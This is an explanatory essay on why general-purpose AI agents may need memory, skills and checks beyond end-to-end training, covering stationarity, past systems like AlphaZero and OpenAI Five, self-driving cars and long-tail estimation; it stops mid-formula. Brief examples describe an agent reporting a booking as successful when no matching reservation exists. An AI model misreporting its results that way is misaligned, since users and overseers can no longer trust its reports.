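# Unbounded task distributions and changing environments for general-purpose AI agents

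## Why general-purpose agents may not repeat earlier end-to-end successes

A general-purpose AI agent is a program that carries out many kinds of task for a user in steps. It might open a web page, click a button or run some code, then read the result and continue until it finishes the task or stops without finishing it. Most such agents use a large language model, a neural network trained on huge amounts of text, to generate each action as text. Users give these agents tasks that no developer listed in advance, on websites and software that other people keep changing.

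Several famous successes of machine learning came from training one neural network on a single task, such as playing a board game or transcribing speech. The network learned to go from raw input to final output, with few hand-made parts in between. Researchers disagree about whether this approach will work for general-purpose agents, which face a much wider range of tasks. Some expect it to, if the training is varied enough. Others think an agent must keep learning while people use it, or that developers must surround the network with memory, written procedures and checks.

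### The parts of an agent

A user asks a travel-booking agent for a Friday flight from Lisbon to Oslo, under 300 euros, with one checked bag. The agent visits airline sites, compares fares, fills in the forms, pays and reports back.

A general-purpose agent chooses its next action using a policy, a rule based on what it has observed so far. Here the policy is a trained neural network, and its weights are the numbers that training adjusts. Developers usually freeze the weights when they release an agent, so the same network books the first flight and the ten-thousandth. The agent can still change its behaviour in response to new input. If a page reads "sold out", those words enter the network's input, and the agent may search for another flight next. This is called in-context adaptation, and it lasts only as long as the text stays in the input.

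A model cannot book a trip on its own. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary for practitioners, describes the model as something that takes in text and puts out text, with no memory between calls and no loop. The harness is the software that calls the model, passes its clicks to a browser, brings back the new page, stores whatever is worth keeping and decides when to stop. Some engineers use "scaffolding" for the instructions and tool descriptions and "harness" only for the running loop, but it is common and simpler to call everything except the model the harness. The glossary repeats a formula that reflects this broader use, agent = model + harness. Two agents with identical weights can behave quite differently if only one of them has a file of the traveller's preferences.

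A trajectory is the full record of one attempt, including every observation, action and returned signal. It can mislead about whether the attempt succeeded. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent whose trajectory may end with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

### Environments and tasks

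People use both of these words loosely, and the argument below turns on the difference. Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, define an environment as an executable set of rules, *E* = (*S*, *A*, *T*, *O*, Ω, *Y*). For an airline's booking site the symbols come out like this:

- *S* is the set of states the site can be in: seats left, current fares, the contents of the basket.
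- *A* is the set of actions open to the agent, such as clicking and typing, or calls to the airline's programming interface.
- *T* is the rule for how an action changes the state. "Pay" turns a basket into a reservation.
- *O* is the set of possible observations, and Ω the rule that produces them from the state. The agent gets the page, never the seat database behind it.
- *Y* is the set of signals that come back: error messages, confirmation codes and, in training, a score.

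Each task takes place in an environment. Zhang and colleagues write a task as *x* = (*g*, *c*, ρ₀, *v*): a goal (Oslo on Friday), constraints (300 euros, one bag), starting conditions (logged out, empty basket) and a verifier that tests for success (a paid reservation that matches the request). The verifier needs to be separate from the goal because a test can fail a result that serves the customer. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in a simulated airline's policy that left the customer better off, but the test as written marked this as a failure.

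If an agent is asked to book a flight to Rome instead of Oslo, the task changes but the environment doesn't. If the airline moves baggage selection to after the payment page, the environment changes, and the same task now takes different steps. Formally, the environment changes exactly when there is a change in *K*(*o*′, *y* | *h*, *a*), the probability that observation *o*′ and signal *y* come next, given the history *h* and the action *a*. Changing only the task leaves this function the same. So does rewriting the airline's server software in a way that no sequence of clicks could reveal, which means the agent's environment hasn't changed.

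The web can be counted as one environment or as many. Zhang and colleagues treat computer use as a setting with open-ended content under a stable interface. On that reading, an agent that clicks and types has a single environment, the browser, and each new airline site is more content inside it. On a narrower reading, each site is a separate environment because it has its own rules. How often an agent meets a "new environment" therefore depends on which definition is used.

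### End-to-end training and the engineered pipeline

*Limits of End-to-End Learning* (Glasmachers, 2017) defines end-to-end learning as gradient-based learning applied to a whole system. The gradient gives the direction in which a small change to each weight would reduce the error at the output, and training takes many small steps in those directions. Because the output error is used to adjust every part of the system, nobody has to specify what the middle parts should compute.

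Older speech recognition systems were pipelines of hand-built stages. *Deep Speech* (Hannun, Case and colleagues, 2014) describes their special input features, acoustic models and hidden Markov models (a statistical model of sequences), all of which experts had to tune. Hannun and colleagues replaced most of the pipeline with one network that turns a picture of the sound's frequencies into letters. The network spelled unfamiliar words by ear, such as "bostin" for Boston, and no practical amount of recorded speech would have contained every word. They therefore added a separate language model, built from text alone, which steered the output towards likely sequences of words. Even this early success relied on something outside the network to handle the long tail, the many rare cases that together make up a sizeable share of the total.

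Glasmachers's definition does not fit agents exactly, because gradients cannot pass through an airline's server. Developers use reinforcement learning instead. The agent attempts a task and receives a score, and training makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely. As in the definition, the final result drives the training of one model, without hand-designed stages in the middle.

Agents can also be built as pipelines. Josh Tobin of OpenAI describes this approach in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s Deep Research Team on Why End-to-End Training is the Future*, an interview from shortly after the launch of Deep Research, OpenAI's web-research agent. The pipeline is a graph of operations in which a language model makes the choices at some nodes, but a human sets the overall order of steps. A travel-booking agent built this way would always parse the request, query a fixed list of sites,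 sort by price, fill in the form and pay, in that order. OpenAI instead trained Deep Research end to end on difficult browsing tasks and let the model choose the sequence of steps.

### The argument

The case against simply repeating the old recipe runs as follows.

1. Earlier end-to-end systems each learned one task, in an environment that was stationary, meaning that its rules and frequencies did not change over time.
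2. General-purpose agents meet an unbounded range of tasks, environments that change, and other agents that adapt to them.
3. A policy that developers train end to end and then freeze does well only on what resembles its training.

Conclusion: general-purpose agents need structure added at deployment, that is, something outside the weights that shapes their behaviour in use.

Premise 1 simplifies the history a little. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, review well-known systems that learned by reinforcement and stopped learning on release. In their account, the environments were stationary or easy to simulate accurately, or the deployments were too brief or too local for drift to matter. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, draw a sharper contrast. They argue that systems in the line of AlphaZero, which taught itself board games, mastered closed problems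 with one precisely defined reward but did not progress to open-ended ones. Strictly, the conclusion does not depend on premise 1. The premise is included to prevent the inference that what worked for Go and speech will work for everything.

Premise 2 contains three claims, each of which could be true or false independently of the others. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) points out that agents working in a computer terminal face such varied tasks and open-ended tools that it is difficult to list in advance which features of the environment will matter. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (Lv, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the "static world assumption" that tools and their rules stay the same between training and use. Real services violate this assumption when they retire interfaces and change formats. Such a change affects an agent more than it would a spam filter, because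 one unexpected reply enters the agent's history and influences every later decision. Behdin and colleagues add that goals can shift when a regulator or an employer changes what counts as good work.

Change that comes from other agents is different in kind because the agent's own policy causes it. If thousands of booking agents all wait for the same midnight price drop, the airlines' pricing software will stop offering it. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) calls this endogenous non-stationarity and notes that a stronger policy may cause a larger shift. Improving an agent before release therefore does not guarantee a smaller performance gap afterward.

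The argument depends mostly on premise 3, in which the word "resembles" is ambiguous. Surface similarity is a poor guide. Lv and colleagues distinguish a tool that is renamed but works as before from one that keeps its name but does something else. For a booking agent, relabelling a button from "Continue" to "Next" should be harmless, but it matters if a button still labelled "Continue" now adds travel insurance. The premise also doesn't specify how broad the training was. A policy trained on ten websites and one trained on a million both do well only on what resembles their training, but the second may encounter very little that doesn't.

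### The missing premise

Grant all three premises. What follows is that a frozen policy, left to itself, will fail on some part of its work. It does not follow that the remedy is added structure, because more training might serve as well or better. The argument needs one more step:

4. Structure added at deployment copes with novelty and change better than further training does.

Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, make the fullest case for keeping an agent's knowledge and procedures outside the model's weights. They argue that weights bind knowledge, procedure and policy together in one static object, so developers who want to correct a single fact must retrain or edit the network and risk damaging its other abilities. The reasons for an action are spread across billions of weights, and the same weights have to serve millions of users with different habits.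 In contrast, anyone can read or correct a line in a text file in seconds, and that line can apply to just one user. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) gives a more theoretical reason. A model that can execute every step of a harness may still be unable to represent the computation that the steps perform together. In that case, training could not build the harness into the model's weights, although a longer written chain of reasoning makes up for this limitation on at least one kind of problem.

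Open-endedness is also a problem for premise 4. Tobin says a hand-built graph gets a team to a prototype quickly but then fails in the real world, because people cannot anticipate every scenario. If developers cannot foresee tasks well enough to train for them, they probably cannot foresee them well enough to write the procedures. Tobin keeps human-written logic only for hard rules, such as never letting the model touch a particular database. A spending limit on the traveller's card would be another such rule.

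Added structure can also become outdated as models improve. An Anthropic engineering post on harnesses for long-running work says that every component of a harness encodes an assumption about what the model cannot do alone, and that improvements in models make such assumptions outdated. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) goes further and suggests that developers who train models inside an agent loop are replacing the scaffolding outright, including the parts that recover from failed steps and decide when to stop. It compares this to Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", the observation that general methods using more computation tend to overtake hand-built knowledge. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) considers a similar idea, that a capable enough model could construct useful procedures for itself. Both works present these ideas as hypotheses.

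Defenders of premise 4 can reasonably reply that structure need not come from a designer's foresight. An agent's memory can record how a site behaved yesterday without anyone having predicted it. *Grow the Harness, Not the Context* (2026) keeps the model and its tools fixed and learns only the harness code, starting from a bare scaffold with no complete strategy. Premise 4 is far more believable for structure learned from experience than for a flow chart drawn before launch. Since every agent has some harness, the dispute can only be about what the harness should include beyond the basic loop.

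### Three rival answers

Suppose the airline has moved bag selection to a page after payment. The booking agent finds no bag option where it expects one, buys the fare without a bag and reports success.

One answer, from Zhang and colleagues, is to vary the rules themselves during training so that an agent practices working out unfamiliar ones. The booking agent would have trained on thousands of generated sites with the steps in different orders, so a missing bag option would not be strange to it. This approach accepts premise 3 but tries to make it harmless by widening the training until almost everything the agent encounters resembles something it trained on. Zhang and colleagues concede that a product with a stable interface may not need such broad training.

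Another answer is to let the agent keep learning after deployment instead of freezing its weights. Behdin and colleagues argue that where the world is too complex for the agent to master, and a reward signal still arrives after release, the best agent never stops learning. They regard broad prior training as a good start but not a substitute, because it is limited by what happened in a finite training phase. Silver and Sutton likewise want agents that live in long streams of experience and adapt over months or years. Our booking agent would adjust its weights after a few missing bags, if someone or something reported them. Behdin and colleagues admit that an agent cannot learn without any reward, and while a booking system confirms a reservation at once, a traveller's annoyance at the check-in desk may never reach the agent.

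The remaining answer, and the argument's conclusion, is to add structure. Zhou and colleagues classify this structure by the weakness it addresses. Memory carries facts from one session to the next, skills (reusable written procedures) keep the agent from improvising the same job differently each time, and protocols give it fixed formats for dealing with tools and other agents. Here the remedy would leave the model's weights unchanged and add a stored note that this airline sells bags after payment, plus a check that compares the reservation with the request before the agent reports success.

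The three differ in whether the correction ends up in the weights before release, in the weights after release, or outside the weights. These categories overlap. Silver and Sutton count in-context adaptation as a form of learning from experience, and Behdin and colleagues say it might qualify as continual learning, though they leave open whether a finite input window is enough. *OpenForgeRL* (2026) trains agents end to end inside the same harness they will use afterwards, combining broader training with added structure. Since a developer can combine all three, the contested word in the conclusion is "need". Testing it would require removing the memory, skills and checks from an agent with the widest training available, then measuring how much worse it performs on sites it has never seen.

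## How fixed the tasks of earlier end-to-end systems were

According to premise 1, earlier end-to-end systems each learned one task, and the rules and frequencies of their environments did not change. People who use the premise to explain why Go was easier than the web usually also assume a third claim, that these systems were tested under the same conditions they were trained in.

Stationarity has an exact definition. Take *t* to be the date of an attempt, rather than a step within it, and write *r* for the reward and *p* for the task distribution, meaning the range of tasks and how often each occurs. Conditions are stationary if, at every *t*:

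- *T*ₜ(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) = *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*), so an action in a given state leads to each possible next state with the same probability;
- *r*ₜ(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*), so the same action in the same state earns the same reward;
- *p*ₜ(*x*) = *p*(*x*), so each task *x* turns up equally often.

The first condition fails if an airline moves bag selection to after the payment page. The second fails if an employer starts to care more about emissions than price, and the third fails in August, when many people in Oslo want to travel to Lisbon.

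The definition doesn't limit the number of tasks, so a system could face ten thousand of them in unchanging proportions. It also doesn't require the test conditions to resemble the training conditions. A speech recognizer trained on recordings from quiet rooms will struggle in a cafeteria, even if neither quiet rooms nor cafeterias ever change. This difference between the conditions of training and use is called distribution shift. Having one task, having fixed rules and being tested under conditions like those of training are therefore independent properties.

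### Atari and the board games

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained neural networks to play games for the Atari 2600, an early home console. Each network took the last four screens as input, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and estimated the score that would follow each joystick action. With the same design and settings for all seven games, the method beat all earlier methods on six and a human expert on three.

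Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*, a post about a 49-game version from 2015, presents the system as a "general purpose learning agent". The learning procedure was indeed general, but the trained networks weren't. Each game had its own, and the network that played Pong had no experience of Breakout. (DeepMind's later XLand agents, which trained across a vast range of generated games, are an exception.)

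The games never changed, but the data Mnih and colleagues trained on shifted as the network learned, because it chose different actions and so received different screens. If the network rated "left" as the best move, its training data came mostly from the left side of the screen, and when its estimate changed to favour "right", the data switched sides too. Most deep learning methods assume data from one fixed distribution. To reduce the problem, Mnih and colleagues used experience replay, which stores the last million frames and trains on random draws from them, mixing data from old and new behaviour. The shift came from the network's own learning and ended with training, while *T*, *r* and *p* stayed fixed, so the conditions were still stationary by the definition above.

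The tests used the same games as the training. Only the reward differed. During training, every gain counted as 1 and every loss as −1, so that the same settings would suit games with very different scores. Training and test games could even be too similar. Mnih and colleagues mention earlier programs that trained on exactly repeatable games and ended up exploiting design flaws in several of them. In the 49-game version, each test game began with a random period of inaction to make such memorized solutions less useful.

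AlphaZero had even more certainty about its environment. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave it "perfect knowledge of the game rules". Its network takes a position and returns a probability *q*ₐ for each move *a*, along with a forecast *v* of the result. A search program then plays out possible continuations, 800 for each move during training. It applies the rules to work out the next position, to detect the end of the game and to score it. The search arrives at better move probabilities πₐ than the network's own, and the game eventually has a real result *z*. Training adjusts the weights to reduce

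(*z* − *v*)² − Σₐ πₐ log *q*ₐ,

plus a small penalty on large weights. The network's forecast moves towards the real result and its first guesses move towards the conclusions of the search.

Silver and colleagues trained separate networks for chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, so each network had strictly one task. The chess network takes 119 layers of board information and the Go network takes 17, so neither could accept the other's input. *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning in games, notes that the method carried over to all three games but a network trained for shogi cannot play Go well, a distinction the Atari case also suggests.

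AlphaZero also kept its search program when it played matches, and examined about 80,000 chess positions a second. This program is deployment-time structure because it sits outside the weights and shapes every move. Although AlphaZero is famous for learning from nothing, hand-written rules ran beside its network throughout. Its programmers could safely hard-code those rules because nobody was going to change them. If the rules for pawn moves changed, a programmer could correct the search in minutes, but the network's evaluations of positions would still be based on the old game.

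The third claim fails for AlphaZero. It trained only against its own latest version, yet it beat opponents it had never played. In 100 games of chess, it lost none to Stockfish, a champion program with a hand-built way of judging positions. In 100 games of shogi, it lost eight to Elmo, the reigning champion program. A narrow task with fixed rules evidently left some room for generalization, although researchers later found strange strategies that defeat superhuman Go programs.

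### Speech and translation

What a speech recognizer or translator writes for one sentence has no effect on the next sentence it receives, so the definition of the task doesn't need *T*. It needs only how often each sound or sentence occurs and what the right answer is. Mnih and colleagues, contrasting their method with this kind of learning, note that the right answers are fixed before training begins.

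The Deep Speech system of Hannun and colleagues had one task, to turn English speech into letters. The neural translators of 2014 typically learned a single language pair from a fixed collection of translated sentences, with a limited vocabulary and a placeholder for every word outside it. By 2016, systems were already becoming less limited to one task. Google had trained one network to translate among several languages, with a marker at the start of each sentence to specify the output language.

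Language changes as people coin words, and unknown names can fill the news within a week. Developers could mostly ignore this because they measured progress on test collections that stayed the same for years, and they could replace outdated models in products with newly trained ones. They worried more about the third claim. Hannun and colleagues added recorded background noise to clean speech so that the training would cover noisy rooms as well as quiet ones. Zhang and colleagues now propose a larger version of this approach for agents.

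### A game that changed during training

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five characters try to destroy each other's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, a system that beat the world champions in April 2019 after ten months of training. During that time Valve, the game's publisher, released three major new versions, with new items and abilities and in one case a changed map. The researchers moved to the version used in the championship match only eight days before it.

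Training a new network after every change would have cost too much time and money. Berner and colleagues instead edited the old network so that it fitted the new conditions and still played as before, which they called surgery. Suppose the developers want to add new information to the input, such as the time until certain creatures appear. One layer of the network computes *y* = *Wx*, where *x* is the old input and *W* a table of weights. The developers extend the table with zeros, *Ŵ* = [*W* 0], and the longer input *x̂* then gives

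*Ŵx̂* = *Wx*,

whatever the new entries contain. At first the network ignores them. Later training moves the zeros to other values if the information turns out to be useful.

No such trick exists for a change in the rules, because the same moves now have different effects. When a new version of the game came out, the developers found that they could switch the practice games over to it, because the old policy still played well enough to keep learning. Where possible, they phased changes in, raising the share of practice games that used them from none to all, to avoid drops in skill. For example, when they let the network decide when to use "buyback", which brings a dead hero back for a price, it used the option worse than the hand-written script had. It then adapted its whole strategy to games in which everybody misused buyback, and its skill dropped.

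OpenAI Five's environment changed several times, and its weights remained usable because training continued. It never had to play an important match on a new version of the game with weights from an old one, so the case is only weak evidence against premise 3, which concerns frozen policies.

Carrying the weights over also seems to have limited how well OpenAI Five played. Berner and colleagues later trained a new network on only the final version of the game. It took two months and about 20% of the computing power of the original run, and it beat the final OpenAI Five in more than 98% of games. The comparison somewhat favors the new network, because its run also avoided ten months of failed experiments with training settings, and most of the twenty-odd surgeries on the original served the developers' own redesigns rather than Valve's new versions. It still suggests that a network can keep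 up with a changing game without reaching the level of one trained only on the latest rules.

The developers also made the task smaller than the one human players face, which removed some of the game's rare situations. OpenAI Five supported 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and hand-written scripts set the order in which it bought items.

There is another source of change in these systems, and it needs no new version. For a player, the opponent is part of the environment. If the opponent chooses action *b* in state *s* with probability π′(*b* | *s*), then, leaving hidden information aside, the player faces the effective rule

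*T*′(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) = Σ_b π′(*b* | *s*) *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*, *b*).

The game's own rule *T* can stay fixed while *T*′ changes whenever the opponent improves. This happens constantly in self-play, where a network trains against copies of itself. AlphaZero's training conditions were therefore nonstationary throughout, even though the rules of chess have long been stable.

A network that trains only against its current version may learn to beat that opponent and forget how to handle others. OpenAI Five therefore played 80% of its practice games against its current version and 20% against older ones. Each old version had a quality score that set how often it appeared. The score fell whenever the current network beat that version, so the network faced the opponents it still struggled against more often. The developers could bring back any past opponent because they controlled both sides of the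 game. Developers of a booking agent can't do this with airlines whose pricing software adapts to such agents.

Berner and colleagues then looked for weaknesses in the system by opening it to the public for four days. It had trained only against versions of itself and had used no human games. It played 7,257 games against 3,193 teams and lost 42, to 29 different teams. Its wins include 3,140 games that people abandoned, so the record is a little weaker than it looks, but the system still did very well against thousands of unfamiliar opponents.

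### Pretraining as one objective over many tasks

The networks inside today's agents go through pretraining first. The developers assemble a huge collection of text and adjust the weights θ to make each next piece of it, *x*ᵢ, more probable given what came before. In symbols, training reduces

−Σᵢ log *q*_θ(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁).

Predicting the next words in a collection of text is, strictly by the definition, one task under stationary conditions, because neither the collection nor the scoring changes during the training run. But this single objective covers an enormous number of tasks that require quite different abilities. The next words might be the French half of a bilingual page, the last line of a proof, or the reply to a customer who has lost a suitcase.

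If tasks are counted in the ordinary way, premise 1 is false of pretraining, the most heavily used form of end-to-end training. Pretraining could be counted as a single task, "predict the text", but then "do whatever the user asks" would also be a single task. General-purpose agents would satisfy the premise as well as AlphaZero does, and it would no longer distinguish the old systems from the new ones.

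Pretraining is weaker evidence on whether end-to-end training needs fixed rules. The training text is already written, so the model's predictions don't change what comes next, whereas a booking agent's click determines which page it sees. The text is also collected only up to some date, while airlines keep redesigning their sites. Pretraining does show that one network can learn a very wide range of tasks from one training signal.

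### Driving in late 2026

None of the three claims is true of driving. A self-driving car meets events too rare to have appeared in its training, builders keep changing the roads, and other drivers react to the car. Yet self-driving works commercially. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, carries passengers on more than half a million trips a week on ordinary streets, according to Popa (2026) in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*. If Waymo's cars were end-to-end systems, they would be a clear counterexample to premise 1.

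Waymo's self-driving cars are only partly end-to-end. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes how the company replaced many specialized modules, such as one for pedestrians and another for traffic lights, with fewer and larger models that learn what matters from data rather than relying on brittle human assumptions. Waymo rejects a purely end-to-end design, in which one network goes from pixels to steering. The cars still carry radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and they use detailed maps that Waymo keeps up to date. A separate onboard system checks every path the driving models propose against physical limits and traffic law, and can block it.

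Waymo says it uses the checking system because people cannot easily understand how a pure end-to-end network reaches its decisions. This is an argument about trust and doesn't establish whether such a network would drive worse. In 2024 Waymo also described a remote human team that responds to queries that a car sends about confusing scenes, while the car keeps control of the driving.

Tesla is closer to the pure version. Since 2024 it has described its software as a single network from cameras to controls. Tesla reported 1 million driverless miles by early September (Dow, 2026, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*), compared with Waymo's 200 million. According to Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*, customers' own cars should start driving without supervision in the second quarter of 2027, and only within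 the boundaries of Tesla's robotaxi service. Such a boundary is an engineered part, though a crude one. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) counts five interventions by remote operators in federal crash reports, though it comes from a critic's blog and warrants some caution.

Waymo's trouble with freeways is the best available example of how changing rules affect such a system. A lane closure temporarily changes the rules by putting a normally legal stretch of road off limits. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. It stopped them the following May, after cars had driven past ramp-closure signs into construction zones (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). The company recalled 3,871 vehicles to correct their software and resumed freeway rides in late July.

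The correction did not prevent further incidents. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) lists eight more in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, then another three on 9 November. On 5 November, three cars entered a closure on one freeway. The next day, another briefly used the shoulder to try to pass police cars that were holding back traffic. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and the company withdrew from freeways everywhere. It then recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 cars, and its remedy so far is to keep them off freeways.

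The second recall that day concerned cars that failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Waymo had corrected the software before filing the notice. In August, Waymo had used an officer's hand signals as its example of a scene that newer models, trained on both images and text, help a car understand.

None of the eleven closed-lane incidents caused a collision or an injury, and Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, so the weakness is narrow. It is also not evidence against end-to-end learning in particular, because the fault could have been in the driving models, the map or the checking system. But lane closures are a familiar kind of change, and even after Waymo had tried once to fix the problem, they were enough to keep the most experienced driverless fleet in the United States off freeways.

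### The form of premise 1 that survives

"One task in a stationary environment" describes the Atari players well and most of the other cases badly. Something weaker does hold for the clear successes. Their developers could produce practice in bulk under very nearly the rules that would apply in use, and when those rules changed, they could train again before it mattered. Berner and colleagues put a similar condition into their own forecast. They expected their methods to solve any two-team contest of pure win and loss, provided that developers could simulate it in hundreds of thousands of copies at once. Premise 1 should therefore read:

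Developers of earlier successful end-to-end systems could run them at large scale under the conditions of use before release, and they retrained the systems when those conditions changed.

Driving only partly fits 1′. Waymo runs its driving system in simulations where the surrounding traffic reacts to the car, because nobody can find every rare event on the road. Its cars still met road closures that the simulations had not prepared them for.

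Even under the revised premise, success at Go doesn't show that end-to-end training will work for everything else. But the premise gives less support to the view that such training has reached its limit, because it locates the obstacle in the supply of training tasks and environments. An emulator contains all of Pong. A booking agent works on other companies' sites and handles user requests that nobody has listed, so its developers would have to know how much of that range they can reproduce in training at all.

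## Task distributions without bound and their long tail

A task distribution is unbounded if no finite list of kinds of task covers all of it. However long a list developers train on, the kinds missing from it make up a nonzero share of tasks.

An endless list of task kinds is a problem for end-to-end training only if the rare kinds together make up a sizeable share of the work. If half of all tasks are of one kind, a quarter of another, an eighth of a third, and so on without end, training on the 20 most common kinds would leave about one task in a million uncovered. Measuring the share of rare kinds requires deciding what counts as a kind.

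### Three senses of "unbounded"

A task distribution is unbounded in the mildest sense when it contains infinitely many instances of one kind of task. People can ask a booking agent for Oslo on 6 March, Bergen on 8 March and so on forever, but the steps stay the same. Earlier systems could already handle this kind of unboundedness. Almost every long game of chess reaches a position that nobody has played before, and AlphaZero handled such positions very well.

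Tasks can also be new combinations of known operations. A traveller might ask the agent to compare fares, move a meeting that clashes with the flight, convert the price to kroner and file an expense claim. If an agent knows 40 such operations, there are 40⁵, or about 100 million, possible sequences of five. Most are useless, but there are still far more useful sequences than developers could train on one by one. The agent has to combine the operations itself, and a mistake in one carries over into the next.

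Finally, some kinds of task did not exist at training time. If an airline starts to auction its seats, the share of tasks that involve winning a seat at auction rises from zero. This changes the distribution *p*, so conditions are nonstationary, and no sample from before the change, however large, contains an example.

Whether a request is a new kind of task or a new combination of steps depends on how finely one counts tasks, as it does with pretraining. Someone who sorts requests by purpose would count bidding in an auction as a new kind of task, but it is also a new combination of reading a price, typing a number and waiting.

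### Estimating the share of unseen kinds

Suppose developers have a sample of *n* tasks. The missing mass is the total share of all the kinds that never appear in it:

*M* = Σ *p*ₖ, summed over the kinds *k* that are absent from the sample.

It is also the probability that the next task is of an unseen kind. The developers can't calculate it directly, because they don't know the *p*ₖ of kinds they have never met. They can estimate it, though, with a method that, according to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023), goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good's work at Bletchley Park in the 1940s. Geneticists use the same quantity to decide how many more genomes to sequence. The Good-Turing estimate is

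*M̂* = *N*₁ / *n*,

where *N*₁ is the number of kinds that appear exactly once.

If a company logs 1,000 requests to its booking agent and 60 of them are the only request of their kind, the estimated chance that the next request will be of a new kind is 60/1,000, or 6%. This works because a request picked at random from the log can stand in for the next one to arrive, with the other 999 as the requests seen so far. Its kind is new to those 999 exactly when it appears once in the whole log, which is true of 60 of the 1,000 requests.

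The Good-Turing method has a fairly small absolute error. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts its worst-case squared error between 0.608/*n* and 0.618/*n*, so its typical error for 1,000 requests is at most about 2.5 percentage points. This is accurate enough to distinguish 6% from 20%, but not 0.1% from 1%. Relative error matters more for small shares, and *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that no estimator can keep it small for every distribution. Long tails are a favourable case, because *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018) finds that the method's relative error shrinks towards zero as the sample grows, at nearly the best possible rate, when the distribution resembles a power law. In such distributions, the share of the *k*-th most common kind is roughly proportional to *k* raised to a negative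 power.

The estimate also assumes that the next task comes from the same distribution as the sample. It therefore covers existing kinds of task that were too rare to appear in the sample, but not kinds that arise later, such as seat auctions.

### How slowly coverage grows

Let the *k*-th most common kind of task have a share proportional to *k*^−1.5. The shares must add up to 1, and the sum of *k*^−1.5 over all *k* is about 2.61, so *p*ₖ = *k*^−1.5 / 2.61. If developers train on the *K* commonest kinds, the share left uncovered is approximately

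(1/2.61) ∫ *x*^−1.5 d*x* from *K* to infinity = 2 / (2.61 √*K*) ≈ 0.77 / √*K*.

Because of the square root, halving the gap takes four times as many kinds.

Even if unseen kinds of task make up only a small share *m* of this distribution, they matter in long jobs. If a job has 50 parts, each drawn independently from the distribution, the chance that at least one part is of an unseen kind is 1 − (1 − *m*)⁵⁰.

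| Kinds covered in training | Share of tasks uncovered | Chance that a 50-part job includes an unseen kind |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.7% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 2.4% | 71% |
| 10,000 | 0.77% | 32% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.077% | 4% |

These figures are optimistic because they assume developers know which kinds of task are most common. If developers train on a random sample of users' tasks instead, most of the sample repeats common kinds. Under the same power law, 1,000 random tasks leave about 9% of users' tasks uncovered and a million leave about 0.9%, so halving the uncovered share takes eight times as many tasks. This is one reason to generate training tasks deliberately, as Zhang and colleagues propose for environments.

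The choice of 1.5 as the exponent matters a great deal. With an exponent of 2, training on the 10,000 most common kinds of task would leave about one task in 16,000 uncovered. With an exponent of 1.1, it would leave 38% uncovered, and halving that share would take 1,024 times as many kinds. Premise 2 could be true with either exponent, but it would be a serious obstacle to training only with an exponent of 1.1.

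Treating the parts of a job as independent is also a simplification. The parts of a real job tend to come from the same site or line of work, so parts of unseen kinds cluster in certain jobs, and fewer jobs contain any than if the parts were independent.

An agent can succeed at a kind of task it has never seen. For example, one that has never met a seat auction may read the instructions and bid sensibly. Suppose an agent trained on 100 kinds handles nine in ten of the unseen ones correctly and never fails on a familiar one. Its failure rate per part is then 0.77%, compared with 7.7% if it failed on every unseen kind, and it fails on 32% of 50-part jobs instead of 98%. An agent that couldn't generalize would need to train on a hundred times as many kinds to get the same improvement. The missing mass is therefore an upper limit on the failure rate due to unseen kinds, and the actual rate depends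 on how the policy handles them.

### Why networks memorize rare cases

Kinds that appear once in the training data matter for learning as well as for estimation. Neural networks often fit nearly all of their training examples, including odd and mislabelled ones, which older theory treated as a fault. Feldman (2019) argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that a learner needs to do this on long-tailed data to come close to the lowest possible error.

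His model is about classification, such as naming the animal in a photo. Each class is a mixture of subpopulations, for example birds of one species seen from one angle. A training set of *n* photos will contain some subpopulations only once. Such a subpopulation may have a frequency of around 1/*n*, in which case it will probably turn up again in use, or it may be so rare that it practically never will. The learner can't tell which from a single photo. If it ignores all such photos, it loses accuracy on the subpopulations that return, so its best strategy is to memorize the labels of all these photos.

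Feldman defines memorization by leaving an example out. For training set *S* and its *i*-th example, with input *x*ᵢ and label *y*ᵢ, the degree of memorization is

Pr[model trained on *S* gives *y*ᵢ for *x*ᵢ] − Pr[model trained on *S* without example *i* gives *y*ᵢ for *x*ᵢ].

A value near 1 means that the model gets the example right only because it trained on it. The central result then gives the price of not fitting the single examples:

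expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × (expected number of single examples the model gets wrong).

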